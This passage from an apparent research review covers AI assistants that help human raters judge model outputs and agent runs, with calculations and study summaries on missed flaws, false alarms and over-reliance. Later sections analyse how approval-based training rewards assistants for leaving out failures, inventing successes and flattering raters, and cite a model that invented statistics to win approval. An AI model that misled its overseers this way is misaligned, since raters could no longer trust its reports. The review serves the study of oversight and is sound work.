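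The restriction has drawbacks. A rater who knows little about databases may not realize that the deletion was dangerous, and the restriction keeps the summarizer from telling her. A misuse monitor has to make inferences, because the same clicks can be part of a test or a fraud. The restriction also doesn't help with required steps that the agent never took, since a missing action can't be observed. To catch those, the summarizer would need a list of what the task required and an instruction to report whether the log contains evidence of each item. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that models would have trouble writing such a list themselves.

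Duan and colleagues have some evidence that restricted summaries retain useful information. They used summaries of earlier agents' runs to train a method that predicts an agent's score on a full benchmark from a tenth of the tasks. Its predictions were off by about four percentage points on average, and got worse when the team corrupted the summaries or used only the pass-or-fail results. But the team gave the summaries to a statistical model, and did not test whether people reach better verdicts with a plain list of actions than with an interpreted account.

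### Accuracy, and use to the reader

Sumers and colleagues had Anthropic staff compare summaries of single interactions with the originals, which included both real use and deliberate attempts at misuse. The staff rated each summary on a four-point scale for accuracy (containing nothing made up) and for completeness. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful.

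Those are high marks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but they include summaries with minor deficiencies, because a rating of "mostly" accurate was enough. The standard was also suited to the summaries' purpose. A summary can be complete enough to show whether someone is committing fraud but omit what a rater would need to judge the quality of the work. Even at this low error rate, if a report on one user draws on 200 interaction summaries, about eight of them will fall short on accuracy.

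Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole users harder to evaluate because they contain broader inferences. Reviewers read each report first. If they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable. This procedure is a good test for false alarms but a weak one for missed violations. If a report omitted a violation, the reviewer had no reason to open the underlying interactions, and the report would look like a correct finding of no violation.

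The evidence for Docent consists of examples. The best one comes from InterCode, a benchmark whose tasks are often used to assess the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In a brief overview, Transluce reports that Docent revealed agents were calling software packages that the test environment lacked. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. A rater who saw only the failures would have underestimated the model, and the improvement confirms that Docent had found a real cause. But one confirmed finding does not show how many of Docent's other findings are wrong.

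Neither Anthropic nor METR compared people's verdicts on agent runs with and without a summary. Yan and colleagues came closer by testing whether what their pipeline extracted from the Diplomacy games was useful to people. Their two studies had conflicting results.

In the first, three developers of the Diplomacy environment read 54 hypotheses about how the agents had changed during training, without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged whether each hypothesis was clear enough to apply to new examples and whether it was helpful, meaning that they would want to explore it further. The 14 hypotheses from the summaries had the highest average scores of any method, 0.90 out of 1 for helpfulness and 0.86 for clarity.

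In the second study, 32 people saw pairs of short game excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to pick the later one. Each person judged five pairs without help and then the same five with a hypothesis beside each. A true and usable hypothesis should have made the choice easier. The study included six hypotheses from the summaries.

| Hypothesis from the summaries | Correct choices with it | Change |
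|---|---|---|
| More focus on attacking Germany | 89% | +41 points |
| More aggressive diplomacy | 33% | −15 points |
| More deceptive diplomacy | 25% | −23 points |
| More willingness to take risks | 22% | −26 points |
| Fewer early eliminations | 20% | −28 points |
| Fewer struggles with the game's controls | 0% | −48 points |

Only one of the six helped, and people did worse with the other five than without them. In a larger test with three language models as judges, only 3 of the 14 hypotheses from the summaries significantly improved the models' choices.

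The table supports only tentative conclusions. It covers 18 hypotheses with 277 responses in total, an average of at most 15 per row. The changes all imply the same unaided score of 48%, which suggests that the researchers used one pooled baseline instead of a separate one for each set of pairs. The excerpts were also only 250 tokens long. Yan and colleagues point out that this particularly disadvantages hypotheses from summaries, which tend to concern whole games. Someone who has read that agents struggle less with the controls as training goes on may pick whichever excerpt shows no struggle, but a lack of struggle in a 200-word passage is very weak evidence of later training.

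A rater with a state summary is in a somewhat different position, because she judges the run that the summary describes rather than an excerpt from another run. Still, the experts' approval did not predict whether people could use the hypotheses. A summary that raters call helpful may improve their verdicts, worsen them or have no effect, and the only way to find out is to compare verdicts made with and without it.

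## How assistance changes raters' misses and false alarms

Researchers comparing verdicts made with and without an aid have to count missed flaws and false alarms separately, because one can fall while the other rises.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a rater judges 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. On her own, she misses 50% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, which makes 100 misses and 40 false alarms.

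The rater then gets a critic that objects to 80% of the flawed outputs and 25% of the sound ones. She accepts 90% of the valid objections and 20% of the invalid ones. When the critic raises no objection, she catches 40% of the flaws and wrongly flags 3% of the sound outputs.

| Output | Critic | Number of outputs | Rater's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Objects | 160 | 16 missed flaws |
| Flawed | Silent | 40 | 24 missed flaws |
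| Sound | Objects | 200 | 40 false alarms |
| Sound | Silent | 600 | 18 false alarms |

With the critic, she misses 40 flaws instead of 100 but raises 58 false alarms instead of 40.

To write this generally, let h be the share of flawed outputs that the critic objects to and q the share of sound ones. The rater accepts a share a of the valid objections and b of the invalid ones. When the critic is silent, she catches a share c of the flaws and wrongly flags a share d of the sound outputs. Then

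miss rate = h · (1 − a) + (1 − h) · (1 − c)

false-alarm rate = q · b + (1 − q) · d.

In the example, the miss rate is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20, and the false-alarm rate is 0.05 + 0.0225 = 0.0725.

If her habits stay fixed, the miss rate simplifies to 0.6 − 0.5h, where h is the share of flawed outputs the critic objects to. This is below her unaided 50% only if h is more than a fifth. If the critic objects to none of the flawed outputs, she misses 120 of them, 20 more than she would alone. The false-alarm rate simplifies to 0.03 + 0.17q, where q is the share of sound outputs the critic objects to, so it exceeds her unaided rate once q is above about 12%.

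The figure of 120 is based on the assumption that the rater is less careful when the critic points out no flaws. But the flaws that the critic overlooks may also be harder to see, which could be why she catches only 40% of them. If that were the only reason, her total would stay at 100 even with a critic that overlooked everything. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how often raters catch the same flaws without help.

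### What an accuracy figure can hide

With the critic, the rater's accuracy rises from 86.0% to 90.2%. She misses 60 fewer flaws but makes 18 more false alarms, an increase of almost half that the accuracy figure doesn't show. This is a net improvement unless a false alarm is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a missed flaw.

The critic's effect on accuracy also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 outputs are flawed, and the rater and the critic behave exactly as before. Without the critic, she misses 10 flaws and raises 49 false alarms. With it, she misses 4 and raises about 71, so her accuracy falls from 94.1% to 92.5%. At these error rates, the critic raises accuracy only if more than about 7% of the outputs are flawed. A trial in which half the outputs contain planted flaws could therefore find a large gain in accuracy from an aid that lowers accuracy in ordinary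 use.

Nor does accuracy distinguish a more discerning rater from a stricter one. A rater who starts to reject anything slightly doubtful will miss fewer flaws and raise more false alarms, although she understands the work no better. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, separates these changes. It assumes that every output gives the rater some impression of how bad it is, that these impressions follow overlapping bell curves for sound and flawed work, and that she rejects everything beyond a cut-off. Her discernment is the distance between the curves, measured in standard deviations:

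z(share of flaws caught) − z(share of sound outputs wrongly flagged),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The unaided rater scores about 1.6 and the aided rater about 2.3. If she had only moved her cut-off until she raised 58 false alarms, she would still have missed about 85 flaws. The critic brought that down to 40, so it made her more discerning as well as stricter.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

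A rater over-relies on an assistant when she follows it where it is wrong and so does worse than she would have done alone. She under-relies on it when she fails to use it where it is right. Each mistake can produce either kind of error:

| What the critic does | Rater's mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to flawed work | Ignores the objection (under-reliance) | Missed flaw |
| Stays silent on flawed work | Trusts the silence (over-reliance) | Missed flaw |
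| Objects to sound work | Accepts the objection (over-reliance) | False alarm |
| Stays silent on sound work | Objects anyway (under-reliance) | False alarm |

Many studies report raters' accuracy separately for when the assistant is right and when it is wrong. These figures measure reliance, but each one counts missed flaws and false alarms together.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied raters' reliance on a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users was accurate. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three specially trained raters as the correct answer for each sentence.

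The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected exact quotations as evidence, explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 usable outputs, the confidence was 0.61.

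The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were more accurate than that, but less accurate than the fact-checker. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority votes of unaided people were right 71.3% of the time.

Jain and colleagues therefore used people's votes on these 280 sentences and kept the fact-checker's verdicts on the other 1,638, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. They chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the result, and they acknowledge that they don't know how well that threshold would work on others.

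### Ten ways to present the same fact-check

The researchers tested whether the fact-checker could still help people on the sentences where it was less accurate than they were. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone. Six saw different combinations of the fact-checker's evidence and reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. Of the other three, one saw only the search results, one saw the search results with the selected quotations, and one saw a debate. The instructions warned the assisted groups that the material could be misleading.

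The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

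The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.

Of the nine forms of assistance tested, only evidence shown without the fact-checker's conclusions significantly raised overall accuracy. The p-value was 0.023, which is modest support given that the study compared all nine forms with one baseline. Showing this evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and made no significant difference when the fact-checker was wrong.

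The size of the gain also depends on which baseline is correct. The appendix gives 67.3% for unaided raters, but a chart caption gives 69.3%. The split figures support the appendix, because their weighted average (0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5) is 67.4%. If the caption were correct, the gain from evidence would be four percentage points instead of six.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did very well when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, they over-relied on it and did much worse than people working alone. The gain and the loss largely cancelled out, so the overall change of about 2.5 points was not significant. The assistant had strongly influenced raters in both directions, but someone who saw only the overall accuracy might conclude that they had ignored it. Verdicts shown with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance, while verdicts shown alone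 did not do so to a significant degree.

Which presentation is better depends on how often the fact-checker is right. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, raters would do better with verdicts and reasoning than with evidence alone once the fact-checker was right more than about 74% of the time. Raters did do better with some fuller forms of assistance than with evidence alone on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident. But on those sentences the fact-checker was more accurate than the raters it was helping, so there was little reason to involve them.

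In the debate group, raters saw two complete fact-checks, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They neither over-relied on the wrong one nor benefited from the right one. This is weak evidence against debate in general, because Jain and colleagues had not trained the fact-checker to argue for both sides. The debate was also twice as long as any other form of assistance, so raters may have stopped reading it.

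All the aids made raters slower, and search results alone took the most time. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Unaided raters with the bonus did better on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. With the bonus, evidence no longer gave a significant advantage.

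### When raters improve with practice

To combine evidence with majority voting, the researchers needed more ratings of each sentence, so they repeated the evidence condition with everyone in their pool eligible. The majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Routing to these raters with evidence was 91.3% accurate on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 89.3% for routing to unaided raters.

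The difference between 89.3% and 91.3% is about 37 sentences, and the evidence may not account for all of it. The unaided votes came from the first round of the study, and many of the people who saw the evidence had practised the task since then. Jain and colleagues mention practice as a possible contributor.

A third round shows how much practice might have contributed. Unaided individuals were right about 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing sentences to them gave 90.3% accuracy, and evidence raised this only to 90.5%. So practice alone could account for about half of the earlier two-point gain, or more, because the third round had fewer votes per sentence and additional votes usually help.

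Once raters had practice, the fullest form of assistance, which included evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time without help and 70.0% with it. A developer who tested this assistant on new raters and kept using it for months could end up with less accurate labels than if she had removed it.

None of these results gives separate rates for missed flaws and false alarms. If an inaccurate sentence counts as a flaw, the study's accuracy figures combine correct judgements of flawed sentences with correct judgements of sound ones. At the accuracies in the table, 280 unaided judgements would contain about 92 errors, and 280 judgements with evidence would contain about 75. That reduction of 17 errors could consist entirely of fewer missed flaws, or it could be the net result of 30 fewer missed flaws and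 13 more false alarms.

Two scoring rules make it harder to infer how errors split between misses and false alarms. The researchers resolved tied votes as "inaccurate", which reduces misses but increases false alarms. They also counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, even though a rater who chose it had neither accepted nor rejected the sentence.

### Research that made raters surer of wrong answers

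Jain and colleagues used one AI to check another's sentences, whereas Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked people to check an AI's answers with research guidance from the same AI. Each of the 106 freelancers they recruited answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban.

Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After that, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI and gave their final probabilities.

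Half of the raters also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written about its own answer, each with a priority. One problem was whether "klaku" or "krixa" should translate "cry" in a sentence about a funeral. The guidance gave high priority to looking up both words, which helps with this problem.

The guidance made no significant difference overall. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did not. Together, the two groups spent about 1,700 hours on research, if everyone took the suggested 20 minutes. GPT-4, whose answers they were checking, was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

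Simple deference, which means copying the AI's answer, is a hard baseline to beat on accuracy but is useless for checking the AI. A rater who defers on all 48 questions approves the 36 right answers and the 12 wrong ones. She scores 75%, with no false alarms, but misses every flaw.

Participants with an accuracy of 74% made about 35.5 correct choices out of 48. A participant who caught 5 of the 12 wrong answers must have rejected 5 or 6 of the 36 right ones. However many wrong answers a typical participant caught, she rejected about as many right ones. A rater who accepted every answer without checking would have almost the same accuracy, 75%, but a developer who needs to find the AI's mistakes would much prefer the participant who checks, provided that someone can recheck the answers she rejects.

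### Why finding no contradiction misleads

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. One participant became more confident in a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Raters make a similar inference when they trust an answer because a critic pointed out no errors in it.

It is somewhat reasonable for a rater to become more confident in an answer when research turns up no contradiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A rater who starts at 75% confidence should move up to about 80% if she finds no contradiction and drop to about 33% if she finds one. Her average confidence across the wrong answers should be about 66% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 33%), below the 75% she started with.

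The participants became more confident in wrong answers, whereas a rater who judges the strength of her evidence correctly will, on average, become less confident in them. They may have searched mainly for support, given too little weight to contradictions or overestimated their chance of finding one. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The study included only 12 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, so the effect might be smaller or larger on other material.

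Weak guidance was part of the problem. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for those 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, or 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A participant could easily spend her 20 minutes confirming minor claims that were true.

An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reports results from two waves of participants. In the first, guidance lowered accuracy from 74% to 72%. In the second, the researchers paid $15 for every correct answer, changed the instructions and found no significant difference. It is unclear why the results differed, because the researchers changed several things at once and the second wave was smaller.

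Another ten people answered the questions with no AI help and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers held good researchers back, but the result makes that worth testing.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had always accepted its answer. People who read its arguments for both answers before chatting were right 73% of the time overall, and they did better than the first group when the model's initial answer was wrong.

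DeepMind's debate group showed no such advantage. Some of the success in catching wrong answers also came from the model correcting itself. In 20 of the 72 conversations where the participant was right and the model's initial answer was wrong, the model had switched to the right answer.

### A team result that deference may explain

Both experiments by Recchia and colleagues followed up an earlier one with more hopeful results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. The questions came from two sets. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which require specialised knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question.

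| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

On both sets, the team clearly beat its better member. But each row for people covers only four participants per task. The researchers had excluded a fifth participant from each task because that person did far better than the rest without help, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. They also revealed the right answer after every question so that participants could learn which strategies worked, but raters judging new work rarely get such feedback.

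Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that participants did worse on exam questions when they talked to the model for longer. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that led to right answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong answers. They were most accurate when they did not consult the model at all. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others, which would raise accuracy without anyone examining the model's reasoning.

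A rough calculation shows that people could achieve the whole gain on the exam questions by deferring to the model whenever they don't know the answer. Suppose each person either knows the answer or picks one of the four choices at random. An unaided score of 57.2% then implies that people know about 43% of the answers. If they defer to the model on the remaining 57%, and it is right on 57.2% of those, the team scores 43% + 57% × 57.2%, or about 76%. The real teams scored 75.4%.

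The close match may be a coincidence, because questions that people find hard are probably also harder for the model. Difficulty could also explain the link between long conversations and wrong answers, since people probably talk longer about difficult questions. Still, people could have achieved the result on exam questions without any skill at catching the model's errors.

The same calculation gives 72% for the story questions, where the real teams scored 76.8%. Participants used the model to find passages they could check themselves, either by asking it for quotations or by searching the story for terms it had mentioned. Recchia and colleagues found no link between longer conversations and wrong answers on this task. DeepMind's raters also did best when given quotations without a verdict, so in both studies the aid that worked pointed people to material they could judge themselves.

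Assistance raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose 26 points, from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose 18 points. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims that they lacked the knowledge to check.

### When a team beats its better member

These mixed results fit a broader pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. To compare different tasks, they expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

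| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. A trial that only compares aided with unaided raters can therefore seem successful even when the AI alone would have been more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that studies were more likely to be published if AI help improved people's performance, so the average benefit of that help may be overestimated.

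Teams of a person and an AI did better than either alone mainly on tasks where people were better than the AI. In an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, the AI identified birds correctly 73% of the time, people 81% and the team 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

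DeepMind's routing creates that favourable condition, because it gives people only the sentences on which they do better than the AI. Even then, assisted raters did significantly better than unaided raters with only one of nine forms of assistance, so the condition seems to make a gain possible but not guarantee it.

Results also varied by task, with teams losing accuracy when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and doing better when creating content such as text or images (g = +0.19), although this gain was not significantly different from zero. A rater who gives a verdict on an output is choosing between fixed options, while writing a critique, as the contractors who worked with CriticGPT did, is closer to creating content.

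Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. An average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions, as happened when DeepMind's raters saw reasoning and verdicts. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that account for the harm each kind of error does, because a single accuracy figure may not reflect rare but very harmful mistakes.

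Most of these experiments predate assistants that write long critiques or summaries. Recchia and colleagues report that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall advantage or disadvantage for teams compared with the better member.

### Code and agent runs

People may need help most with long agent runs. *AgentLens* (2026) describes informal experiments in which people graded coding agents by reading a long record and applying several pages of criteria, which it calls exhausting and error-prone. An AI judge agreed with the human graders at least as often as they agreed with one another. This doesn't show that the judge was accurate, since the judge and the graders may all miss the same flaw.

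*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports errors by unaided raters. An expert rechecked 30 higher-quality runs that human annotators had marked as successful in AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' runs, and found that eight had failed. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the annotators accepted an item with a phone screenshot.

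The paper calls this a false positive rate of 27%, but it is the share of approvals that were wrong, not the share of flawed runs that raters missed. The two can differ greatly: in the example at the start of this section, the unaided rater misses half of all flaws, yet only 100 of the 860 outputs she passes, about 12%, are flawed. With a sample of 30, the true share of wrong approvals could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 46%.

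To measure both misses and false alarms, experts would have to recheck rejected runs as well as accepted ones, because false alarms occur only among rejected runs. Detecting a fall in the miss rate from 50% to 40% by the usual statistical standards would also take nearly 400 judgements of flawed runs with the aid and as many without it. If each judgement takes half an hour, raters would spend almost 400 hours on the flawed runs alone.

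## Whether the assistant gains from misleading the rater

An assistant can mislead a rater out of ignorance, but training can also reward it for doing so. Lang and colleagues leave out this possibility because in their model an agent can change a log only by changing what happens on the computer. The paper mentions a case that doesn't fit the model, in which an AI system manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. An assistant's message doesn't fit either, because the assistant can write the same sentence whether a run went well or badly.

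### Adding a message to the rater's view

The following extension of the apparent return, G_obs, is not in the paper. It adds the assistant's message, m:

G_obs(s, m) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s), m) · G(s′).

An account of a finished run doesn't change the run, so the true return, G(s), stays the same. The account only affects the rater's belief, B. If it is accurate and she trusts it, G_obs moves closer to G.

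Now suppose that G_obs is the assistant's reward, and that a successful run and a failed run leave the same log. G_obs depends on the run only through the log, O(s), so any given message earns the same reward after either run. An assistant that has fully learned this reward has no reason to describe the two runs differently, so its message gives the rater no information beyond what was in the log.

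A message the rater trusts can also make her suspicion useless. In the CUDA example, hiding a failure did not benefit the agent if the rater was suspicious enough. Suppose she reads and believes a summary saying that the agent stopped after installing the drivers. She then values the run at 1 whatever happened, whereas she would value an openly logged failure at −4. The agent therefore gains by hiding the failure, however suspicious she was before she read the summary.

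### A hundred installations

Suppose 40 of 100 installations succeed, and only the assistant can see which ones. If the assistant earns reward whenever the rater approves an installation, it reports success all 100 times.

| Assistant's reports | Rater's response | Missed flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Believes them | 0 | 0 |
| Always "success" | Believes them | 60 | 0 |
| Always "success" | Ignores them and rejects everything | 0 | 40 |

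A rater who ignores the reports could also approve a random share x of the installations. She would then make 60x + 40(1 − x) = 40 + 20x errors on average, which is lowest when x is zero. If both kinds of error are equally bad, her best option is to reject every installation, including the 40 sound ones.

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model, in which a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In an equilibrium of the model, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extreme cases. If both sides want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If their interests are exactly opposed, the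 receiver does no better than if the messages were meaningless, or "babbling" as economists call it.

The installation example lies between these extremes. The assistant gains from approval whether the installation succeeds or fails, while the rater wants to approve only successes. If writing "success" led to more approvals than writing "failure", the assistant would always write "success", and the rater would have no reason to treat the words differently.

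A biased sender can still convey some information if the estimate it wants depends on the truth. Crawford and Sobel found that such a sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Suppose the quality of a run is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The rater wants an accurate estimate, and the assistant wants her estimate to be 0.1 too high. With the usual squared-error losses, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which lead the rater to estimate 0.15 and 0.65. At a quality of exactly 0.3, the assistant is indifferent between the messages because the estimate it wants, 0.4, is halfway between those two. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the rater learns nothing from the messages.

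People don't behave exactly as this theory predicts. In experiments cited in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), senders revealed more than they would in equilibrium, and receivers could give biased messages too much or too little weight. A model in training may not reach an equilibrium either. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a theoretical paper about senders that learn by reinforcement, shows that payoffs can exceed those of the best equilibrium even when the two sides' preferences differ.

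Some of an assistant's messages are easier to verify than others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A comment that quotes a faulty line of code is close to verifiable disclosure because the rater can look at the line, whereas a summary of a run she cannot see is close to cheap talk.

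### What each training signal rewards

An assistant can mislead a rater by leaving things out, by making things up or by flattery, which here means telling her what she wants to hear or already believes. Whether the assistant gains from this depends on what it is rewarded for.

| What earns reward | Omission | Invention | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human critiques | No gain, but the assistant copies people's omissions | No gain, but it may copy claims it has no basis for | No gain, but it copies people's tact |
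| Raters' approval of the critique | Costs nothing if the rater doesn't know of the flaw | Pays if she can't check the claim | Pays if she prefers critiques that agree with her |
| Raters' approval of the evaluated work | Leaving out failures pays | Inventing successes pays | Praising the work pays |
| Agreement with known truth | A wrong verdict costs reward, but gaps in the explanation may not | A wrong verdict costs reward, but a false explanation may not | No gain |
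| Defeating an opposing assistant | Leaving out whatever helps the opponent pays | Pays unless the opponent or the rater exposes it | Pays if it sways the rater |

Imitation is the only one of the five that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the work. A critic trained by imitation can still be misleading. If people wrote "I ran this and it crashed" in their critiques, the model learns to write such sentences even if it can't run anything.

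An assistant can gain from flattering the rater even if it isn't hostile to them. In the theoretical model of *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), an evaluator chooses between the answers of two systems, only one of which has the relevant information. The uninformed system, whose only motive is to be chosen, gains by giving moderate answers, because these are more likely to agree with what the evaluator already knows. The paper also describes an equilibrium in which the evaluator's way of choosing counteracts this incentive and the informed system tells the truth.

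### Critics that have to seem useful

A critic rewarded when raters approve of its critiques has a reason to object too often. Suppose it gets +1 for a comment the rater accepts, −1 for one she rejects and 0 for making no comment. The rater in an earlier example accepted 90% of valid objections and 20% of invalid ones. At those rates, a valid comment earns 0.8 on average and an invalid one loses 0.6, so commenting has a positive expected reward whenever the comment has more than a 43% chance of being valid (0.6 / 1.4).

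If the work is harder to check and she accepts 40% of invalid objections, an invalid comment loses only 0.2 on average, and the threshold falls to 20%. If she accepts more than half of them, the critic gains by inventing flaws in perfect work. Raters may also consider a critique with no comments useless. If the first rater scored such a critique −0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 43% to about 21%.

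CriticGPT shows that training can counter this tendency, since it invented fewer problems than ChatGPT even though it learned from raters' judgements of its critiques. It tended to leave out kinds of error that contractors seldom planted, as one would expect if raters don't penalise a critique for omitting a flaw they don't know about.

Even a reward based on known correct answers can push a critic towards one kind of error. In *Critique-RL*, a critic comments on answers to school mathematics problems and another model then revises them. When the critic earned reward for every correct revised answer, it became too cautious. Its comments rarely led the other model to spoil correct answers, but they didn't get much better at helping it fix wrong ones.

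The researchers also tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a correct one, 0.2 for a correct answer that stayed correct and 0 for a wrong final answer. The critic then corrected more wrong answers but was no better at leaving correct ones alone. The reward sizes may explain this. If an objection is as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one, objecting raises the expected reward whenever the answer has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. The researchers fixed the imbalance by first rewarding the critic for correctly judging the original answer, and by keeping that reward when they later trained it on revisions.

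### Assistants that gain when the work passes

If an agent writes its own final report and raters judge the report together with the work, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to write reports that get the work approved. A summarizer trained this way tends to make raters miss flaws, as in the installation example, because it can earn approval by leaving out failures.

Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence that training a model on approval can lead it to mislead human raters. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people for this task and 10 computer science and engineering students for the programming task, and sampled 250 questions for each. Raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and no one saw the same question twice.

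Approval rose in all three set-ups, and raters reached more wrong verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | All wrong verdicts | Missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

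The researchers measured missed flaws only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Raters didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before.

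The model's arguments were more convincing after training. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted raters that something was wrong. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and raters found its made-up evidence more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, which the rater cited as a reason for agreeing.

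For comparison, the researchers trained models with actual correctness as the reward. When these models were wrong, they misled raters far less often. This suggests that the misleading arguments came mainly from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

This experiment tested the evaluated model, not an assistant. Like an assistant's messages, the arguments accompanied an answer and were meant to influence the rater's verdict, but raters could look for the evidence in the passage themselves. A summary of a run that nobody else has read would be harder to check.

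A search of recent papers found no experiment in which researchers trained an assistant on the approval of human raters who couldn't check its messages and then measured how many flaws those raters missed and how many false alarms they raised. The contractors who rated CriticGPT's critiques could at least check the most important point.

### Critics that have to win

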